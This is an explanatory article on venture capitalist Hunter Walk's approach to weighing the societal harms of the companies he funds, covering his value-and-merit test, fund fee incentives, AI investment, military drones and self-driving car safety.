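# Hunter Walk on how venture investors should weigh AI's societal harms

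## Who Hunter Walk is and his rule for what to fund

Hunter Walk is a venture capitalist who co-founded Homebrew, a San Francisco firm that invests in very young technology companies. He has blogged about technology and investing for many years, and he often writes about what investors owe to people whom a company may hurt. He addressed this most fully in 2014, when he wrote about anonymous messaging apps. His later remarks on artificial intelligence are mostly short posts and comments on links.

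Walk came to investing from product work. By his own summary, he was a management consultant and spent a year at *Late Night with Conan O'Brien* before he joined the founding product and marketing team at Linden Lab, which made the virtual world Second Life. He moved to Google in 2003 to work on AdSense, which places ads on other people's websites, and later led consumer product management at YouTube. In 2013 he started Homebrew with Satya Patel, a former Google colleague. Patel had been running product at Twitter, Walk recalled in *An Interview with Hunter Walk*.

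### Homebrew's money

Homebrew is a seed investor, meaning it buys a small share of a company at its start, often before the company has a finished product or any revenue. Most venture firms invest the money of limited partners, the outside institutions and people who commit capital to a fund for ten years or more. The firm earns a yearly management fee, usually about 2% of the money it manages, and carry, usually about 20% of the profits. At 2%, a $90 million fund pays its managers $1.8 million a year whether or not any of its companies succeeds, and a fund ten times larger pays ten times as much.

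Homebrew raised three funds of this kind, which Newcomer's *Going Evergreen (w/Hunter Walk)* lists as $35 million in 2013, $50 million in 2015 and $90 million in 2018. Homebrew invested the last fund in 31 companies. Walk says in *Does valuation or ownership matter more to a seed VC?* that the firm aimed to own 10–15% of each and usually paid $1–2 million for its stake.

In February 2022 the partners announced that they would invest their own money instead of raising a fourth fund. Homebrew (2022) explained that a bigger fund was the obvious next step, but that too large a fund would "actually work against our goals and values". The new vehicle is evergreen, meaning that it has no end date. Walk (2022) wrote in *2022 Was The Year We Decided To Not Raise Another Venture Capital* that he and Patel gave up future management fees and that they expected carry from the older funds to replenish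 the money they invested. They dropped the ownership target, and their typical cheque fell from nearly $2 million to between $100,000 and $500,000. They made 11 investments in the first year and had reached 56 by late 2025.

Walk and Patel explained the change as a way to work closely with a few founders and be happy doing it. Neither presented it as a way to turn down objectionable companies, but it plausibly makes refusal easier. When they managed other people's money, passing up a profitable company would have cost their investors a return. Now they bear that cost themselves, and they have no next fund to raise on the strength of their results. Their limited partners had not been forcing them to invest in objectionable companies, though. The "vice clauses" in their agreements could only restrict what the fund bought, for instance cannabis businesses that handle the plant. Walk calls these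 clauses "nothing burgers" and recalls that they only required him to ask for approval.

The smaller cheques also make a refusal matter less. Homebrew used to lead most of its deals, and losing a lead investor is a problem for a founder because that investor's commitment lets the rest of the funding round close. A founder who loses a supporting cheque of $300,000 can probably find another.

### The value and merit test

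Walk wrote down his rule while he was still investing the first fund. On a Friday night in March 2014, Marc Andreessen posted a long series of tweets about the ethics of social software. Andreessen co-founded Netscape and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in 2023 he wrote a manifesto for faster technological progress. *Venture capitalist Andreessen unleashes tweetstorm* (Bayers, 2014) quotes a passage in which he wrote that designers, investors and commentators should ask whether some of these systems are "legitimate and worthy" from a moral point of view, not from that of user engagement or investment return. *Will safety ever be 'baked in' to social apps?* (Collier, 2014) reports another tweet, in which he said that everyone chooses daily whether to lift other people up or tear them down, and that the choice matters more for those who design, build, advertise on or fund such software.

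Andreessen didn't name a company, but most readers thought of Secret, an app launched that January that let people post anonymously to friends and friends of friends. It had just raised $8.6 million, and people in Silicon Valley were using it to gossip about one another.

Walk replied the next day, 15 March, with *Are We What We Fund?* (2014). He took up Andreessen's closing point, that investors need to consider the implications of what they fund, and left aside the design of anonymous products. He wrote that, as an employee and as an investor, he asks whether a company creates "both value AND merit".

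Value, the easy half, means a sustainable, highly profitable business that rewards the team, its partners and its investors. Merit is "fuzzier", and he reduces it to the question "is the world a better place because this product exists?" To answer it, he considers the product's primary use, why it exists, and whether the team can hold to that purpose over time, rather than whether somebody could abuse it. A company must have both value and merit, so he declines one that would probably make him money if he could not defend it by his own beliefs.

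Walk applies the rule only to himself and nowhere in the post says that all funds must refuse what he refuses. He writes of "my" moral compass to avoid speaking for Patel, although he adds that they share values. He reasons that an investor who does not believe in a company's mission makes a poor partner for its founder, and that this is the investor's problem. If someone else wants the deal, he writes, "Great, go fund them and let it play out." He took the same position in an interview from about 2017, The Framework Project's *Hunter Walk*, using the example of fantasy sports played for cash. A founder might sincerely think that the entertainment makes the world better. Walk did not share that belief and so was probably the wrong investor, but he didn't think the founder was "fundamentally wrong".

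Other investors draw the line by category. In STVP's *Creating Culture in Venture Capital* (2024), an investor at the firm Precursor says it has ruled out some categories entirely because they do not make the world a better place, and that enough neutral or positive companies remain to choose from. *Vice Capital* (2025), an interview study of how startups in "vice" industries find money, gives the traditional list of those industries as adult entertainment, alcohol, tobacco, weapons and gambling. Outsiders can check whether a firm keeps to such a list, but they cannot check Walk's judgment in the same way. No traditional vice list would have excluded a messaging app, though.

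The test can also commit Walk to a company that other people condemn. If the founder and Homebrew think the company worthy but the world does not, he thinks Homebrew should obviously fund it, "100% by ourselves if necessary." Public disapproval is therefore not in itself a reason to decline. It is less clear how far he could act on this today, since Homebrew's cheques are now much smaller. In his 2026 post *Five Questions with Growth Expert Dakota McKenzie*, Walk also observes that the big venture firms' interests have become so alike that a startup outside them struggles to raise its next round, and that its early backers must be ready to fund later rounds themselves or find money elsewhere. He was writing about unfashionable companies, not morally disputed ones, but a disputed company would presumably face the same trouble.

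### The test on his own record

In the 2014 post, Walk applies the question to three of his former employers and says he asked it before joining each one. In his view, all three bet on people and their ability to create things, and each had a side he did not like.

Some behaviour in Second Life bothered Walk, but he thought the community guidelines and the company's ability to enforce them had progressed well. AdSense at times paid "a whole bunch of spammy sites" along with the small publishers of original work it was meant to support, but he points to the Google teams that kept making improvements to reduce the abuse. YouTube carried videos and comments that made him uncomfortable, yet he judged its "overwhelming use" to be positive. Each product passes his test for much the same reason: its main use is good, and people are working on its problems.

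That second part was hardly true of YouTube's comments, as Walk admits. Twice during his time there the company planned to improve them, and both times the resources or designs changed. He counts this among his failures as a product leader. He compares it to the "broken windows" idea in policing, which holds that visible neglect invites more disorder: if YouTube did not show that it cared about the neighbourhood, the residents had no reason to care either. The neglect was also visible to outsiders. Fortune's *Can web publishers tame comments* (2013) warned that the first comment under a given video was likely to be "horrifying or idiotic", because the site showed the newest comments at the top.

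YouTube overhauled its comment system in late 2013, after Walk had left, by tying it to Google+, Google's social network. The Next Web reported that the change at first increased spam and that a petition against it drew more than 223,000 signatures. Good intentions and a large budget were evidently not enough. The episode matters for the test because Walk knew the team's resolve firsthand. He ran consumer product and wanted the problem fixed, but other priorities came first.

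### What became of Secret

Walk never had to apply the test to Secret, since anonymous social apps fell outside Homebrew's focus. The term "primary use" makes it hard to apply on his behalf. The investor Mark Suster, quoted in Business Insider's *We Asked 3 Startup Founders If They Are Responsible For The Poisonous* (2014), thought that such apps could offer solace to lonely people, but that Secret at the time was gossip and slander. If he was right, the app's actual use differed from the reason for the product within two months of launch. Walk mentions both in his post but does not say which should take priority. The test is even harder for a seed investor, who often has to decide before the product has any users, with little more to go on than the founder's stated purpose.

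Secret responded to the criticism by adding a feature that detected people's names in a message and warned the writer to think before posting. In July 2014, four months after Andreessen's tweets, Index Ventures and Redpoint Ventures led a $25 million round that valued the company at $100 million. The journalist Jessica Lessin had predicted something like this on This Week in Startups' *Secret sharing, sexist bullying at Github, Airbnb big raise* (2014), where she argued that such apps would continue whether or not venture capitalists invested. In this case many did invest, despite a public rebuke from one of the best-known venture capitalists. An investor can avoid taking part in the harm by refusing to invest, but one investor's refusal did not keep Secret off the market.

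Secret shut down in April 2015. *Secret's out* (Hackett, 2015) reported that the app had attracted 15 million users and raised about $35 million, and noted many complaints of bullying and reports that users were leaving. David Byttow, the chief executive, wrote that the app did "not represent the vision I had when starting the company". This reads very much like an admission that the company had not met Walk's last condition, that the team keep to its purpose. *Secret shutdown* (Primack, 2015) reported that investors could expect roughly $10 million back, and that about $6 million of the final round had gone to the two founders personally.

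Secret is an easy case in hindsight because it also failed as a business, so value and merit led to the same conclusion. The test would be more useful for a company that made its backers rich while doing lasting damage, but the 2014 post names no company that Walk turned down on those grounds.

### How well the rule holds up

Frank Warren, who founded the anonymous postcard art project PostSecret, rejected the distinction between use and abuse outright. He had pulled his own app after three months because of abusive content, and he told Business Insider that an app whose design permits misuse is a bad investment as well as a moral failure. Michael Heyward, chief executive of the rival app Whisper, took Walk's side, arguing that the chance of a crash is no reason never to ride in a car. Warren's standard looks too strict, since it would exclude email and the telephone. But societies accept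 cars together with seat belts, driving licences and compulsory insurance, so Heyward's comparison supports safeguards and helps Walk less than it seems to.

Two weaknesses seem more serious. The first is that Walk offers no unit or threshold for merit and no way to settle disagreements about a product, so an investor who wants a deal badly enough can usually find a description of its primary use that sounds good. The second is that a product used at large scale can be good in nearly all of its uses and still do a great deal of harm. Walk's biography cites billions of YouTube playbacks a day. If one playback in ten thousand hurt somebody, there would be 100,000 injuries per billion playbacks, and "overwhelming use is positive" would still be true. The people hurt may not even be users, as with those whom Secret's users gossiped about.

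Walk addresses measurement only implicitly, by using the rule just to guide his own conduct. A person can reasonably act on conscience without a scale that others accept, but a limited partner or regulator can't learn much from the test about what Homebrew will fund. Walk says more about side effects. He doesn't excuse the spam on AdSense or the comments on YouTube. He asks whether the people in charge keep working to reduce the damage, and he faults himself where they did not. The test therefore judges side effects by how the team responds to them. This suits a seed investor, who can form some opinion of a founder long before there is any usage to study. But it also relies heavily on character, and the YouTube comments went unfixed even under a manager who cared about them.

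By 2021 Walk was asking for something more concrete, at least in one field. In *Why I Worry About Venture-Backed Mental Health & Addiction Startups*, Walk (2021) wanted these companies to plan in advance for their own failure, including how they would move patients to a new provider, how long it would take and what it would cost. A company in trouble might have to spend its remaining money on moving patients rather than on one last attempt at growth. Patients can suffer even if nobody abuses the product, because its primary use is treatment and the company may run out of cash. An investor who knows how often startups fail can foresee that harm when signing the deal.

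## Founders' values and the pressure to grow at any cost

A startup that spends its last money on one more attempt at growth is often doing what its investors want. In his posts from 2025 and 2026, Walk argues that venture firms now earn their money in ways that reward size and fashion, and that some founders learn to chase the same things.

### What a partner earns from fees

In spring 2025 Walk wrote *Praise Our Lord For Secondary Markets*, a defence of seed investors who sell their shares before a company goes public or is acquired. One of his reasons was that partners at large and small funds no longer have the same incentives. Partners used to get rich from carry, and those at small funds still hope to, but Walk wrote that partners at very large funds "get really rich off fees regardless".

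Under typical terms of a 2% annual fee and 20% carry, a $5 billion fund collects $100 million a year in fees, while a $90 million fund collects $1.8 million. If the small fund invests $2 million in a company, gets back $40 million, and makes money overall, its partners receive $7.6 million of the $38 million gain, which is more than four years of fees. If the large fund invests $100 million and triples it, its partners receive $40 million, which is less than five months of fees.

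On these numbers, a partner at the large fund should find it easier to turn a deal down, because one success matters so little. The pressure to invest comes from the need to raise the next fund. A $7 billion fund would pay the firm $40 million a year more in fees than its $5 billion fund did. To raise it, the partners need to invest the first $5 billion, which means finding fifty companies at $100 million each, and show impressive gains, if only on paper. Walk notes that fee income can affect a firm's incentives to keep the stated value of its holdings high while it raises new money. A partner who refuses a famous company on moral grounds gives up some of the gains the firm could show investors and gets nothing in return, since the harm would have fallen on other people.

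An investment firm's size also affects which outcome it prefers. Walk describes large firms that would rather make five times their money on $300 million than ten times on $30 million. The larger investment earns a profit of $1.2 billion and the smaller one $270 million, so these firms have a reason to push a company to take more money, even if it might do better with less.

Homebrew's partners now invest their own money, so when they turn down a company that succeeds, they give up all of the profit rather than the fifth they would have earned by investing other people's money. Even so, Walk wrote in *Can You Be Part of the System Without Also Being Part of the Problem?* (spring 2026) that they had always wanted the firm to be small enough to say no to investments that made them uncomfortable "from a values perspective", and that using their own capital makes this even easier.

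Andreessen Horowitz (a16z)'s *The Case for Scaling Venture* defends large funds, arguing that startups now compete with technology giants and need far more money than they used to, so venture firms have to grow as well. The firm says the largest funds haven't shown the bad returns that would be expected if they had outgrown their opportunities. Good returns would answer a charge that large funds invest badly, but not Walk's point that the partners would get rich even if the returns were poor.

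### Unicorns and false demand

The investor Aileen Lee coined "unicorn" in 2013 for a startup worth at least $1 billion. A startup's valuation usually comes from the price of a small part of the company. An investor who pays $50 million for 5% values the whole company at $1 billion, though nobody has offered to buy all of it at that price.

On 21 July 2026, Walk wrote in *Three Words That It's Time For Us To Leave Behind* that "unicorn" was a sharp term when it described something rare but now "poisons our entire way of thinking about success". He calls the valuation a paper mark, and says that some founders strive for it, the investors who set it want to say they own unicorns, and journalists treat it as a measure of quality. Lee partly agrees. She told Fortune in 2024 that the word describes a point in time and that people may have "over-rotated on it a little bit" for the sake of something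 short-term.

Walk had raised the subject that spring, when he recommended an essay by Bethany Crystal, who once worked at a venture firm. Crystal complains that the industry came to celebrate people who write cheques more than people who build companies. Walk commented that striving to be a unicorn "helped break some part of our community". He added that founders who opt out often depend on AI tools made by "mega-unicorns".

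A founder can also chase growth figures before there is much demand behind them. Product-market fit is the stage at which a definite group of customers clearly wants what a company sells. On 14 July 2026 Walk, in *Product Market Fit is Hard to Find*, described three false versions of it:

- **Forced figures.** A smart team in a big enough market can almost always reach the numbers that investors expect before a Series A, the first large round after seed, if that is its only goal. It may still be selling different things to customers who have little in common.
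- **A free product.** The founders avoid charging because they fear that nobody would pay. Walk accepts a deliberate delay, and he makes exceptions for some consumer and open-source products.
- **A leaky bucket.** The user count rises, but the people who sign up don't stay.

Walk thinks false product-market fit can be worse than none, because the company increases its spending and runs faster "towards a cliff". His best example of a team that avoided this is Graphite, a maker of software tools for developers whose seed round Homebrew led in 2020. Customers were already using the founders' earlier product for testing and releasing mobile apps. In *Graphite Gets Bought By Cursor* (December 2025), Walk recalled that the founders could have "forced" that version to a Series A, given the money available and their credentials. Instead, they shut it down and reused some of the code. He blamed bigger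 rounds and nervous new investors for rushing other founders through this stage.

The example is clearly biased, since Walk was describing a success he had funded. Brad Hargreaves gave him a less happy example in a 2026 interview. Hargreaves's shared-housing company, Common, raised venture money when such businesses were fashionable. Six to ten companies raised large rounds, competition squeezed margins, and Hargreaves says Common and many of its rivals made bad economic choices "in the name of grow-at-all-costs".

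These accounts mostly describe losses to founders, employees and investors. Customers can also lose when a company with false fit collapses, especially if it treats patients, like the mental health startups Walk worried about in 2021. His 2026 post doesn't make that connection.

### Following the crowd

Venture investors call a company "consensus" if most large firms would already like to own part of it. In *Win The 'Sure Things' Or Find The Hidden Gems*, Walk (2021) wrote that people wrongly see a moral difference between backing such companies and looking for neglected ones, and that an investor can win by being very good at either.

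Walk has since become less comfortable with the crowd. In June 2026 he wrote *Some investors shape markets, while others are shaped by them*, about venture capitalists who tell him they must raise bigger funds because their competitors have. He called this "true but insufficient as an operating principle". He expects many of them to decline slowly into mediocrity while earning more and more from fees. In *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* (2026), Peter Walker of Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for startups, mostly agrees with critics who say that huge funds overpay for credible founders with obvious ideas. He argues that this pushes venture capital towards enormous wins or complete losses.

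Walk's practical advice is more cautious than his criticism. In an autumn 2026 post he recommended "pre-consensus" investing, in which a seed investor backs a company that the big firms will want within 6 to 24 months. Walk thinks doing this well is more about being early to a trend than starting one. Such an investor still has to guess what the large funds will like, so their taste still determines which companies get money. a16z's *Is non-consensus investing overrated*, a podcast discussion between investors at large and small firms, also covers the risks to founders who stray too far from the consensus, and Walk and the large firms hardly differ on those risks.

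Walk also has a stake in the argument. He co-founded Screendoor, a fund of funds that invests in new venture firms instead of directly in startups. He has written that one reason for creating it was to threaten existing firms that want to stay mediocre. If limited partners moved their money from giant funds to small new ones, the firms Screendoor backs would benefit.

Those firms need paper gains too. Many young startups now raise money through SAFEs, contracts that give an investor shares later, often with a cap on the valuation that sets the price. Early backers may wait a long time for a new share price to report. In *SAFE Adjusted TVPI* (June 2026), Walk suggested they add a column to their reports that values each holding as if the company had sold shares at the cap. He told them to disclose the terms, show the standard figure alongside and remember that auditors have not approved the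 method. His advice is candid, but a cap is even weaker evidence of a company's value than the unicorn valuation he dismissed a few weeks later.

### Heart in the game

People in venture capital used to say that founders, staff and investors all had "skin in the game" because none of them could easily sell their shares. Walk wrote on 2 June 2026, in *With all the AI money sloshing around Skin in the Game*, that this no longer holds because partners live well on fees, shareholders can find ways to sell early, and good employees always have other offers. He thinks some of this is good for the industry. In a 2025 post, he had argued that seed investors need to sell early, partly because companies now take more than ten years to go public.

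Walk now looks for "heart in the game". He wants founders who would put the company on their tombstones and wouldn't leave for a job offer that hurts their early backers and remaining staff. He wants teams that care about the problem and one another. He also asks investors for courage, by which he means putting something at risk for a startup, caring more about the outcome than the next markup, and not disappearing when a company struggles.

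Walk's example is Ambrook, which makes financial software for farmers. He believes that everyone there could probably earn more elsewhere, such as at a leading AI lab, and that they stay because they want both satisfaction and money. He also praised the company that summer for spending six weeks teaching its whole staff to use AI tools and then publishing the materials. Homebrew has backed Ambrook since its first fundraise, so Walk is praising one of his own investments. He doesn't compare Ambrook with equally committed teams that failed.

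Walk says Ambrook's staff want a "double bottom line", which usually means profit plus some benefit to society. He defines it here as "satisfaction and dollars", and the satisfaction is the employees' own. He says they care whether farmers' businesses grow, but the test in his post is about commitment. Strong commitment could make a harmful product harder to stop, since a founder who wants the company on a tombstone is unlikely to be the first to close it. Graphite's founders, by contrast, were willing to drop a product that customers were already using.

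### A moral compass that "is spinning"

In the summer of 2026, Walk wrote a short tribute to two friends who had died, technology writer Om Malik and former YouTube CEO Susan Wojcicki. He contrasted their kindness with an industry that "feels like its moral compass is spinning right now", and asked readers to celebrate such people while they are alive. In the tribute, he didn't say which companies or decisions he had in mind.

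Walk's link posts show more clearly what bothers him, though they often relay other people's arguments. In *Vice Signaling is Poisoning Tech*, from Thanksgiving week 2025, he recommended an essay by Philip Rosedale, who founded Linden Lab, where Walk once worked. Rosedale believes in free markets but thinks that capitalism without further principles leads to monopoly and extraction. He asks entrepreneurs to play on "hard mode", following rules of honourable conduct even when these make success less likely. Walk found it both comic and tragic that such conduct needs a brand name. He wrote that shirking responsibility and "getting yours at others' expense" feels like "lazy, soft, uninspired building".

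Walk's posts on fees make plain that hard mode puts a founder at a disadvantage, because a rival who doesn't adopt it can show investors faster growth.

The same post links to Jasmine Sun on "vice signalling", the habit of advertising one's ruthlessness to seem bold. Sun worries that Silicon Valley now punishes visible earnestness and that the public will remember who bragged while getting rich. Walk found this encouraging because Sun and the other critics he linked to had done real work in the industry and wanted to "help remodel the house". Insiders may well know which changes are practical, but the people a product hurts are often outsiders. A few months later, Walk advised people in technology to keep talking to outsiders and to accept that they might be wrong.

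Walk is wary of investors who attack particular startups. In August 2025, in *When Slack Went Down All The Time*, he linked to an essay by the investor Kyle Harrison about Cluely, an AI startup whose stunt marketing Harrison disliked. Walk wrote that he is usually sceptical of such criticism unless the behaviour is "egregious", and that investors should examine their own conduct. He applauded Harrison for using most of the essay to criticise venture capital and himself. Walk didn't say whether he thought Cluely was harmful.

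### Bad incentives and public harm

Anil Dash, a writer who has raised venture money as a startup chief executive, starts from the same fees and reaches a much harsher conclusion. In *VC isn't VC anymore* (2 September 2026), he calculated that a firm charging 2% a year on $50 billion takes in $1 billion annually whether or not its companies survive. He calls the handful of firms this large "Cancer Capital" and says they use their wealth as political power. By his figures, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders put $115.3 million into the 2026 midterm campaigns, up from $63 million in 2024. He also blames these firms for speeding up the construction of unwanted data centres and the decay of popular apps.

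The political spending is the best-supported part of this argument, because Dash cites tracking based on election filings. The essay doesn't link any app's decline to a fund's fee income. A week later, in *Cancer Capital*, Dash accused large firms of sharing founders' confidential plans and funding copies of companies whose founders they disliked. He has seen evidence that convinces him, but readers can't check it because the founders won't speak publicly.

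Dash says that venture firms have dropped their old rule against backing direct competitors, and Walk agrees almost completely. In February 2026, Walk responded to news that investors were backing both OpenAI and Anthropic by listing the excuses firms had offered over the years, ending with "Now it's just straight up YOLO".

Dash and Walk disagree about what a decent small investor can do. Dash warns founders that such an investor's decency "can't protect you from the structure", since a company that succeeds will probably need a giant fund later. Graphite followed this path. Homebrew led its seed round, and a partner from Andreessen Horowitz later sat on its board. Walk says he learned a great deal from that partner, and nothing in his account suggests harm. Dash wants founders to avoid venture capital where they can. He also wants regulation, and pressure on pension funds to withdraw their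 money. Walk thinks a person can stay in the system if they believe it "isn't corrupt at its core", as he does. He concedes that he may have designed this reasoning to justify his own choices.

Neither man's argument against fees would show whether a product is harmful. A betting app passes all three of Walk's checks for product-market fit if the same kind of customer pays for it and opens it every night, and its founder may be patient, sincere and devoted to the team. Even so, Walk wrote in a spring 2026 post about an essay by the economist Paul Krugman that Homebrew has not invested in gambling startups, partly because the field interests the partners less and partly because they worry about "turbocharging these models with tech and venture dollars". He judges the founders as he once judged those in fantasy sports: they "likely aren't bad people".

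That objection is based on what gambling does to people and doesn't depend on venture partners' fees. Walk asks other investors only to have "redlines" of their own. He was less sure about prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome of events. He doesn't think they have to copy casinos, but noted that much of their marketing and trading already concerns sports.

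## How Walk judges AI companies and their risks

Walk has not published a comparable general rule about which AI companies an investor should refuse, and he has not written at length about the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. In most of his writing on AI, he discusses its business prospects or comments briefly on someone else's article. Homebrew's investments in military drones and self-driving cars are better evidence of the risks he will accept, because the software in both fields can kill people.

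### Is AI a bubble?

Over the 2025 holidays, relatives kept asking whether AI was a bubble. Walk answered in *My Mother-in-Law Wanted to Visit a Data Center* (December 2025) by splitting the question into four.

Walk saw no bubble in the technology, which he ranked with the personal computer, the internet, cloud computing and the smartphone. He wrote that people can believe in AI "without having to assume it can achieve AGI or Superintelligence", meaning AI that matches people at most tasks or far surpasses them. He expected large gains in simple repetitive work and in very complex analysis such as drug discovery. The jobs in between looked harder to him, which involve several steps done away from a computer, a feel for the situation, or "five 9s" (99.999%) accuracy. He also saw no bubble in revenue. He thought society would need three to five years to learn to use the existing models even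 if all work on new ones stopped that day.

Walk worried more about the money. He thought an investment bubble was likely, and compared the trillions planned for data centres to the telecoms boom, when companies overbuilt networks that stayed useful for years. He expected returns on AI to be disappointing but positive overall, though some companies would become worthless. He answered "Absolutely YES" to the question of whether private AI companies were overpriced.

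The technology has since moved faster than he allowed for. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR's tasks are largely software work with checkable answers, so they cover only part of the middle ground that Walk considered difficult.

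AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. The drop doesn't settle whether Walk was right about prices, because he was judging private companies and the index reached its record ten months after he wrote.

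That autumn, in *Will the US Government Become AI's (SI?) Lender of Last Resort?*, Walk wondered whether a long slump would lead the US government to buy shares or debt in Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps some companies that rent out computing power. He cited the government's recent "golden share" arrangements with Intel and others as a precedent and put the chance at "nonzero". A rescue would move some of the investors' losses to taxpayers, which raises the question of what investors owe outsiders, but Walk only offers a forecast and doesn't say whether he would welcome a rescue.

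### Shield AI

Shield AI, based in San Diego, makes military drones and the software that flies them. Homebrew's *Shield AI Raises $200 Million to Further Development* (2023) explains why the firm backed it early. Homebrew wanted founders who think about their effect "on the world as a whole" as well as on their bank accounts. It wrote that the company began when one brother, back from a military deployment, asked the other whether technology could gather information instead of putting soldiers and civilians in danger. Homebrew also wrote that the products had saved lives, had intercepted illegal goods and were then in use in Gaza, and it called Shield AI a "responsible startup".

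Walk wrote in 2014 that Homebrew should back a company it believed in even if the world did not, and Shield AI is probably the closest case in its portfolio. Dorm Room Fund's *From Startup to Defense Tech Leader* recounts that 29 of the first 30 investors passed. The other offered $5 million on condition that the company make selfie drones instead. Co-founder Andrew Reiter said he would rather go out of business, and the founders turned the money down. Ryan Tseng, another co-founder, said in CSIS's *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025) that it took another year to get an offer they could accept, for $800,000.

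Those 29 were not necessarily moral objectors. Tseng recalls that people in Silicon Valley openly opposed military work, but also that investors thought a defence startup could not make money. When his brother first proposed the idea, Tseng himself thought it was an amazing mission but "a dumb business". Dorm Room Fund, which did invest, worried about a battery that lasted 20 minutes. The story also comes from people who turned out to be right about the business, which was valued at $5.6 billion by 2025.

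Shield AI's first product fitted Homebrew's description well. The Nova was a small four-rotor drone that flew into a building ahead of soldiers and looked for ambushes. Mathews (2025) reports in *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* that Israeli forces used it in October 2023 to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza. But the Pentagon spends little on drones of that size, and Shield AI has since discontinued the Nova. In 2021 the company moved to the V-BAT, a much larger surveillance drone that can fly for 13 hours and costs about $1 million.

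In Ukraine, the V-BAT finds targets for other weapons. The first aircraft Shield AI sent failed because Russian jamming cut them off from GPS and their operators, and engineers spent about eight months adapting the company's autonomous software to fly them. In a test in summer 2024, a V-BAT located a Russian surface-to-air missile system and alerted the Ukrainians, who hit it with a rocket. In April 2025, another flew about 80 kilometres into Russian-held territory and helped destroy two military headquarters and barracks. That October, the company unveiled the X-BAT, an autonomous fighter jet it hopes to start producing in 2029.

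The 2023 rationale is still true but incomplete. A drone that spots targets keeps its own side's soldiers out of danger, but the product now also helps to kill people when it works as intended. Walk's distinction between a product's primary use and its abuse is little help here. Whether finding a barracks for a rocket crew makes the world better depends on the war and the customer. Many people who approve of arming Ukraine would hesitate to arm some other governments, and Shield AI also sells V-BATs to Egypt. Its chief executive, Gary Steele, expected more than half of its 2025 business to come from abroad.

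Tseng told CSIS that the founders planned from the start to "climb the aviation food chain" by building an AI pilot for small drones and then moving it into more powerful aircraft. They began with small drones partly because "nobody would give us the keys to a jet". If they told investors the same thing at the time, an early investor could have foreseen the fighter jet. Walk asks whether a team can hold to its purpose. This team plainly did, giving up $5 million when it had no other offer, and the same persistence took it from scouting buildings to building a warplane.

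In 2024 one of the company's V-BATs tipped over during a test with the US Navy, and a serviceman who rushed to catch it grabbed the propeller and lost the tips of three fingers. Mathews obtained a summary of the Navy's investigation through a records request. Because of poor signal, it took 45 minutes to contact the emergency services, although Shield AI says a trained employee gave immediate care. Investigators found that the company's briefing lacked sufficient emergency instructions and that its training for tip-overs included no practical exercises.

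V-BATs stayed on the ground for two weeks, and Shield AI blames the accident for missing its revenue target by $100 million. Shield AI added a warning near the propeller and hands-on training, and later a way to launch and land the drone without human involvement. Tseng denies that the company had any deeper safety problem. Walk judged AdSense by whether people kept working to reduce the damage, and by that standard Shield AI responded well. Still, anyone could have foreseen that a drone that lands upright might fall over near its handlers, and the company added hands-on training only after somebody was hurt.

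### Cruise and the cost of delay

As a Google employee, Walk followed the company's early work on self-driving cars. Homebrew later joined the seed round of Cruise, which Kyle Vogt started in 2013 and, according to Y Combinator's *Cruise*, sold to General Motors for $1 billion. Homebrew's *Big Fish, Little Fish*, written when the firm was five years old, already calls Cruise a "prior portfolio company", so Walk seems to have had no money in it when he wrote his later posts on self-driving cars.

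In mid-2023, while Cruise's cars were still driving around San Francisco, Walk wrote *I Can't Stop Marveling at SF's Driverless Cars*. He described watching the cars with his daughter and called them a "moonshot in motion", though he admitted they were imperfect. On December 26, 2025, he summarized two other posts, saying that in 2017 he had worried people would measure the safety of these cars in an "illogical and emotional" way, and that in 2024 he had urged regulators "to let more people die to move this space forward".

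That is a startling thing to ask of a regulator, and the case for it rests on arithmetic. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose self-driving cars eventually do all the driving and cause half as many deaths per mile. They would then save 20,000 lives a year. If regulators delay the whole rollout by a year, every stage arrives a year late, including the last, so the total loss is one year's saving at full adoption, or 20,000 lives. Few of those deaths would come early in the rollout, because self-driving cars save only about 200 lives in a year when they cover 1% of all miles.

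Now suppose the early cars kill 50% more people per mile than human drivers. If they drove 1% of miles, they would kill 600 people a year where human drivers would have killed 400. Three such years would cause 600 extra deaths. On these numbers, the sacrifice is worthwhile if it brings the finished technology forward by more than eleven days.

The result looks overwhelming mostly because it assumes that the cars will end up much safer than human drivers and that putting them on public roads early will speed up their improvement. A bad accident could easily reverse that speedup if it turned the public against the cars.

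The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles by January 2026. Waymo's director of safety research told him that the cars had cut crashes causing serious injury or worse more than tenfold. Two of Waymo's crashes were fatal, though its cars were not directly responsible for either. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, or about 1.6 per 127 million, so Waymo's two deaths are no evidence either way.

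Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan says that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that the company chooses which data to share. Both caveats are fair, though Liu is "quite confident" that self-driving trips will eventually be safer. A halving of deaths is therefore a plausible assumption, but nobody has measured it. The record also covers only Waymo, since Tesla and Zoox have driven too little for anyone to judge them.

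Zipper warns that comfortable robotaxis will probably make people travel more by car, a problem that better cars would not solve. If deaths per mile halve but miles rise by 30%, yearly deaths fall from 40,000 to 26,000, which saves 14,000 lives instead of 20,000. If deaths per mile fall by only a fifth and miles rise by a quarter, yearly deaths stay the same.

### Who agreed to the risk

The security writer Bruce Schneier presents two opposing medical comparisons in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A neurosurgeon argues that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that self-driving cars have reached that point. A writer with a forthcoming book on the technology replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths, and that a drug company cannot excuse the deaths by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway.

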